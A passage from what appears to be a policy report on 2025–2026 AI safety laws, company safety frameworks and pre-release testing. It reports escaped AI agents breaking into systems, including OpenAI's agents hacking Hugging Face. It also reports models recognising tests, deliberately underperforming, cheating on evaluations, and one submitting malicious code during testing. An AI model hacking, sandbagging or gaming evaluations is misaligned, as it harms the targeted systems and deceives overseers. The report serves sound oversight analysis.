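The law did worse with the break-ins by escaped AI agents in the summer of 2026. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to OpenAI's case, and that Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, called this a mistake. This is partly because the law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in usually causes neither. SB 53 was written to gather evidence, but it missed the kind of early warnings that a reporting law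 ought to collect. Ziosi and colleagues list better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs.

There is little sign that SB 53 has delayed a release. It imposes no waiting period, and a developer can publish its transparency report at launch as part of the system card, a longer document that large developers usually publish with a model anyway. The limits on access to Mythos had other causes. A company might have quietly postponed a launch by a few days to finish its paperwork. But in the one prominent dispute under the law, critics complained that OpenAI had released a model too soon.

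### The case for transparency first

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) is one of the fuller defences of these three laws. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The history of compute thresholds supports this view, as does a company's ability to revise its framework in weeks.

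Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves developers room to experiment and lets lawmakers base later rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This argument is persuasive for harms that start small but weaker for a pandemic, because the first demonstration of the risk could be a catastrophe.

A law can also be useful when it mostly repeats what companies already do. Brookings observes that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies say they follow, which holds them all to the same rules. A careful developer no longer has to worry that a rival will save time by publishing nothing. And a company can no longer legally drop its framework quietly, although it can weaken it.

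Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. OpenAI has used "reverse federalism" to describe the strategy of having states pass matching laws that become a national standard before Congress acts. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he told reporters that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws already amount to a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

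The similarity of the state laws weakens the complaint in Trump's December 2025 order about fifty different regimes, at least for frontier models. Matching one another's laws has led states to weaken some standards and strengthen others. New York dropped its ban on risky releases to match California, but it kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which Illinois then copied. Illinois also tried to protect its audit requirement from a weaker federal law. A developer may comply with federal rules instead of the Illinois act only if those rules require equivalent outside audits. Congress could still override all three states, and California's SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

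The states have made less progress on sharing information with each other. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential reports to other states. New York's act already lets its office send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. The proposal would cost little, and a state emergency office would not have to judge a model's risks using only the reports it had received itself.

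### The criticism that disclosure sets no minimum

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that a violation by OpenAI would be especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He summarizes the law as letting a company adopt whatever voluntary safety plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as the company doesn't break the plan or lie about it. That summary is fair, because two companies that found the same dangerous ability in their models could both comply even if one withheld its model and the other released it with a warning.

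Weak verification makes this worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute fits that prediction, since the accusation came from a watchdog group and reached the public through a magazine. The paper also quotes Newsom conceding that the bill "does a little, not enough". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the final law's weakness to lobbying by the technology industry.

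Other critics think the law demands too much. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and impose heavy compliance burdens. The right to redact addresses most of the concern about exposure. The concern about compliance burdens is hard to justify because the law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

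Supporters of transparency often reply that disclosure is only the first step. Ziosi and colleagues, who want these laws to succeed, write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". (One contributor to their report has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the California office that receives incident reports.) The first-step argument depends on officials learning enough from disclosure to decide what to require next. Leaving break-ins and stolen weights out of incident reports is therefore a more serious fault than the small fines, because it denies officials the evidence they would need to decide whether a minimum standard is necessary and where to set it.

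## How companies changed and kept their commitments, 2025 to 2026

California's law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks, so the law can be only as strong as what the developers write. The most demanding promise in the first frameworks was to halt when safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI qualified that promise in April 2025, and Anthropic withdrew most of it in February 2026, less than eight weeks after California's law took effect.

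### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, kept the High and Critical ratings from the 2023 version and dropped Low and Medium. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model rated High makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one rated Critical creates an unprecedented danger.

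In 2023 OpenAI said it would release a model only if safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. Under the new text it can release a model rated High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The old version also judged models with their safeguards in place, so the change was smaller than Fortune (2025) made it sound when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously refused anything above medium. But the old rule named a rating that the protected model had to reach, while OpenAI now judges case by case what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the result "isn't much of a commitment".

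Other parts of OpenAI's policy became stricter. In 2023 its staff could freely use a model rated High, but a model rated High for cyberattacks now needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. OpenAI also promised to halt development of any model rated Critical until it had specified the safeguards such a model would need.

The new clause on rivals lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and publicly announce the change. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

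If a rival released a model that would help anyone make a pathogen, OpenAI's filters would prevent less harm, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead. The third condition would hardly restrain OpenAI, since even a weak filter protects more than no filter. The first condition would matter much more, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met that condition.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

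Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. PC Gamer quoted those words when Anthropic dropped the promise. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, was more detailed. If a model required level 3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

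A footnote weakened these commitments by allowing Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that the risk Anthropic added would then be small. If Anthropic lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 version had allowed such a change only in an extreme emergency.

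Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as those it already has. Security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

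Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met this threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

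That leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. A revision in April 2026 made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks best, though any company can do that with or without a policy.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its models had come close to some thresholds, but tests had not shown whether they had crossed them. A laboratory trial of biological risk gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Governments had shifted their focus towards competitiveness and economic growth. One company might also be unable to build some safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for later models, such as security against the most capable states, which the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible".

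Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding public goals, and by 2 April Anthropic had met two of them by launching research projects on ambitious security methods and finishing an internal report on data retention. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy, must both approve the report.

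Anthropic published four more revisions by July, which strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April it gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July it stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, because some of the material was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

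### Google DeepMind and the frameworks written for regulators

Google DeepMind's framework now covers more dangers than it did in 2024. Version 3.0 has thresholds for misuse, automated machine-learning research and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR examined this version in December 2025 and found that it still contained conditions for halting both deployment and development. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, lists Google DeepMind with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as companies that have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Both findings could be right, since a company can keep a promise to halt while adding conditions to it. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without its executives'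 agreement.

OpenAI and Anthropic each now have a separate document for meeting legal requirements. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as the framework that California's law requires. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore not violate that law. The legal document still commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable levels", though OpenAI decides which levels are acceptable. It also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does.

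### Whether one company should pause alone

Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its influence over policy and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In the race model, this is the problem of a leader slowing down by more than its lead. Anthropic conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition forced it to.

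Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they thought was best.

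They also report Anthropic's view that the old policy gave a company a reason not to admit that its model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it meant paying for expensive safeguards or stopping. Anthropic faced a decision of this kind on 10 February, two weeks before it rewrote the policy. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. The determination may well have been correct, but outsiders had no way to tell. Version 3.0 of the policy then removed that threshold and the duty to make a full safety case once a model crossed it.

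The main objection to the rewrite is that a promise to pause matters most when competition is intense. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by waiting, so it hardly needs a promise. Williams and Freund add that a real pause would have shown governments that a leading developer believed its own warnings. A report that calls the risk unacceptably high but defends the release would have much less effect. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though Mowshowitz preferred an open retreat to a silent one later.

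The case for dropping the promise is strong where the promise meant a long halt in training, since a rival could use that time to build a much better model. It is considerably weaker where the promise meant holding back a finished model for a few weeks, because the company could keep working on the next one. Anthropic's record supports this distinction, since it put its level 3 safeguards in place on its own and "at reasonable costs". It could probably have kept an unconditional promise not to release a model without adequate safeguards, and made only the halt in training depend on its rivals. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for other companies, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

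### Two attempts to grade the companies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. For each score, they recorded the passage that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

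Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard draws on aviation, which has had decades to develop its methods. It is more useful to compare companies with what the industry has already promised. A framework that combined the best score any company earned on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined framework would get 75% and the median was 20%. Companies could improve their governance by copying ordinary corporate practice, without waiting for new science, yet seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

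All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their measures against loss of control mostly described research still to be done. Stelling and colleagues also found promises that had weakened without clear justification. They warned that standards could fall across the industry when several companies measure risk relative to competitors. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, so its 34% is for the earlier version, which still promised a pause.

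The Future of Life Institute tries to judge nine companies' conduct as well as their documents in its index. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, which the institute averaged on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
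|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The overall grade combines different measures, including privacy, watermarking, military use and whether the company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. Four of the nine companies didn't return the survey, and they received four of the five lowest grades, so those grades may partly reflect missing answers rather than bad practice. Mistral came last even though it had signed the EU Code of Practice, but the index stopped collecting evidence two months before the EU could enforce its rules.

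Both assessments put Anthropic first, and both found that companies describe their precautions too vaguely for outsiders to hold them to much. Grading documents is a good way to detect this vagueness, but it can't show what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written promise may not reflect practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

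Anthropic has done both more and less than its written policies required. Its 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet that April it withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking ability. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had broken its own policy in small ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic could report the delay because it had set itself a three-month deadline. A company that promises to test "as appropriate" has no deadline to miss, so a precise framework may produce more recorded violations than a vague one.

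### What safeguards cost

The clearest figures come from Moonshot, a Chinese company that was not among the twelve developers with published frameworks in December 2025. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so about five sixths of the improvement remained.

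The model was competitive despite the safeguard. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and a month later the model led all open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). But the safeguard probably improved safety only modestly. A model that scores 81% is still good at hacking, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the missing knowledge back in. Removing the material does have one advantage over teaching a model to refuse, which is that a user who strips out the refusals doesn't also recover the knowledge.

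Safeguards on hosted models require staff and computing power. Anthropic expected its level 3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that means a fifth more computing for the same work, a job that took ten days would take twelve on the same chips. That is a substantial burden for a company short of chips, though a much smaller one than stopping.

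### When a framework changed a release

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time, because its models might have crossed the biological threshold. To meet the standard, it built classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy made it develop them. The policy therefore changed how Anthropic released its models but didn't prevent their release.

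Anthropic also changed its standard that month, and version 2.2 no longer required the company to defend the weights against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that hold them. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that a biological attack would more likely follow from users defeating the safeguards than from a theft. But it narrowed the requirement in the same month that it first had to meet it, which illustrates a weakness of frameworks that companies write for themselves.

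On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first time the company had rated a model Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards.

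OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that the pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. This is close to the halt that the first frameworks promised. The framework may not be the only reason for the pause, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, only weeks earlier. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while Astra was on hold, and a company that defines adequate safeguards only once it has a model to sell can largely decide how long its halt lasts.

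OpenAI remained near the front of the field after the pause. By mid-November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second overall, behind a model from Anthropic. One short pause doesn't show what a long one would do, but it is evidence against the claim that a company can never stop alone without falling behind.

OpenAI has since argued for stricter checks during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to present their safety evidence in a structured document before continuing reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally the document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules. By December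 it was proposing shared checks for leading developers, because a company that holds back on its own can fall behind the others.

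## What tests before release can show

OpenAI rated Astra Critical based on its evaluations, and Anthropic cited inconclusive tests as one reason for dropping its promise to pause. The laws also depend on tests. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) notes that the EU Act, California's SB 53 and the Seoul commitments all call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined. The EU Code of Practice asks for "state of the art" methods, but experts don't yet agree on what those are.

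### How testers look for dangerous abilities

The cheapest way to test a model is to ask it questions. Experts write a set of problems, such as diagnosing a failed virology experiment, and compare the model's answers with a key. A developer can run the same set on every new version, so question sets are good for comparing models. They are much weaker evidence of what a person could do with a model, because a beginner may not know the technical terms in the experts' questions or notice when an answer is wrong.

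Question sets can also test safeguards. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 prompts that range from ordinary biology to topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. A model gets one score for refusing hazardous prompts and another for answering benign ones. The second score is needed because a model that refused every prompt would get a perfect first score but couldn't help a biology student.

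To find out what a model can do by itself, testers give it tools and a goal, such as finding a flaw in a program, and let it work through many steps. If the model succeeds without cheating, that is good evidence that it has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better tools, a better prompt or more computing power. Most of these tasks also have a clear goal and a score that a computer can calculate, unlike much real work.

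In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model with safeguards. One successful attack proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that they are secure. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% per attempt (at 95% confidence), and a popular service may face far more than 100 attempts. Real attackers may also think of methods that the experts missed.

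A controlled trial compares people working with a model to people working without it, as in OpenAI's sample test with undergraduates. Because researchers assign participants at random, a large difference between the groups is unlikely to come from differences in skill. Of the types of test, this one best fits thresholds about what a novice could achieve. But it is slow, and its result strictly applies only to the people, tasks and models in the trial.

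### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a biology laboratory in Massachusetts. Their tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants also practised pipetting and measured RNA.

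The researchers gave 77 participants access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave another 76 access to the internet alone. They switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. Participants received safety training but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on the design, but had no authority over it.

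| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24–2.62; P = 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Core tasks, estimate from pooled data | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69–2.35 |
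| A typical task, estimate from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74–2.62 |

People with models did slightly worse on the main outcome, but only nine people succeeded across both groups, so the estimate is very uncertain. The interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times it. The P value means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that the models are useless.

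Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Given the success rate they observed in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if the models doubled a novice's odds of success, and a 73% chance if the models tripled them.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The pooled analysis of all five tasks gives an 85.5% probability that models help with a typical task. The researchers added it because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis. Still, the pooled analysis's upper limit of 2.62 is decent evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners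 into competent virologists.

The chat logs help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave wrong sequences and reagents for DNA assembly. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Some of these limits came from the users, who may improve with practice.

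The trial also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. A trial with novices can't show how much a model helps a trained scientist, either. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons.

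Later models may help novices more. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its own tests found Claude Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift", according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A company may like the publicity of having a powerful model, but Anthropic's caution also made its product less useful. At launch, it passed almost all biology questions to an older, weaker model, so people who asked about their symptoms or lab results got worse answers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new rules cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's testing.

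### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic has to turn evidence like this into a yes-or-no decision about each model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains its two current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

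On 1 September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave that model the same rating. Opus 5.5's test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

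Comparing each model only with the last one could let small increases in danger add up. Anthropic partly guards against this by naming weaknesses that a model would have to overcome. But a model that had overcome four of five weaknesses might get the same rating and safeguards as one that had overcome none. A company could respond sooner if it defined intermediate warning levels before seeing the results. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among recent changes to company policy.

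Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His objection is strong because tests on today's model can warn about the next one only if ability grows fairly smoothly. The test intervals in the first frameworks depended on the same assumption. Anthropic also lists sudden change with scale as a limitation in its misalignment assessment.

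There is a precedent for such a jump. In 2024, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that on three of four measures these models brought a one-off rise in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast as other models'. Those measures mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the same pattern may not hold in biology. If a jump in biology did come, the developer might well detect it when testing the finished model, but could then have a dangerous model with no safeguards ready.

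### METR's time horizons

METR measures how capable models are at software work by their time horizon. It pays skilled people to do many tasks and records how long each one takes. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work without supervision.

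*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold in a year. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which implied growth of a little more than threefold in a year. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, whereas the best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

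Models' time horizons have become harder to measure as they have grown. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes, and concluded that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or of copying itself beyond its developer's control. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide partly because METR's test had few tasks left that were hard enough. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it then had. Short horizons had been a good reason to think a model couldn't do much harm by itself, but that reason is disappearing as horizons grow.

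Harder tasks are expensive to prepare because people have to be timed doing them first. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Policymakers can therefore trust the trend more than the figure for any one model, but safety frameworks apply their thresholds to individual models.

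METR also gave models tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

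Some critics think the headline figures mislead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to use METR's chart to predict when AI will replace researchers, but it is less reassuring about computer attacks. Hacking is more like METR's tasks than most office work is, because a break-in has a clear goal and the attacker can usually tell whether it has worked.

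### Testing time and release schedules

Outside testers often have little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

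METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before release and tested it on five tasks. METR says measuring a time horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people must review any run in which the model may have cheated. Ten business days is therefore enough for roughly one standard evaluation and leaves little time to investigate surprising results. METR examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds.

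Anthropic published its assessments of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November. An eight-week trial that began the day Opus 5.5 came out would still have been running when Mythos 5.2 appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic also each released a new model during the trial run by Hong and colleagues, whose paper came out six months after the trial ended. A developer could partly address this problem by running slow trials on an earlier model and quick tests on the new one, but it would have to assume that the two models were similar.

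Test results can also go out of date after a launch. SecureBio now reruns its biology prompts regularly. Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Over roughly the same month, the share of hazardous prompts that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80%. Both developers had apparently changed the filters around their models. A report written before release would have missed both the improvement in Opus 5.5 and the decline in Grok 4.7.

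Outsiders need good access as well as time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could read the model's raw reasoning and use a "railfree" version of it, according to METR (2026). But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Opus 5.5, though METR signed off on the final text. METR takes no payment for these evaluations, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains, but it still depends on the companies for early access. (Governments test some models under separate agreements.)

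### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to real use if the model can distinguish the two. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this more often, and also exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests before release could miss dangerous abilities. A model might behave better than usual during a test, which would hide a harmful tendency. It might also perform below its ability and so appear not to have crossed a capability threshold that it has crossed.

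Before GPT-5's release in August 2025, METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls such underperformance unlikely, but the review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident, so its conclusion rests partly on information that only OpenAI had. Reviewing a model's written reasoning also works only if that reasoning reflects what the model is really doing. Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

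Cheating can distort even a simple measurement of ability. METR found that its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated problem runs. Testers can make evaluations harder for models to recognise by making them more like real work, with real tools and internet access, but this creates its own dangers. In July 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project.

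## Claude Mythos and government review before release, 2026

By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. This evidence of dangerous capabilities was harder to dispute than most, including the laboratory trial with novices, because the people who maintained the software could check the flaws. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. Eight weeks later, President Trump, whose administration had spent 2025 removing obstacles to AI development, signed an order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before release.

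### Who received Mythos

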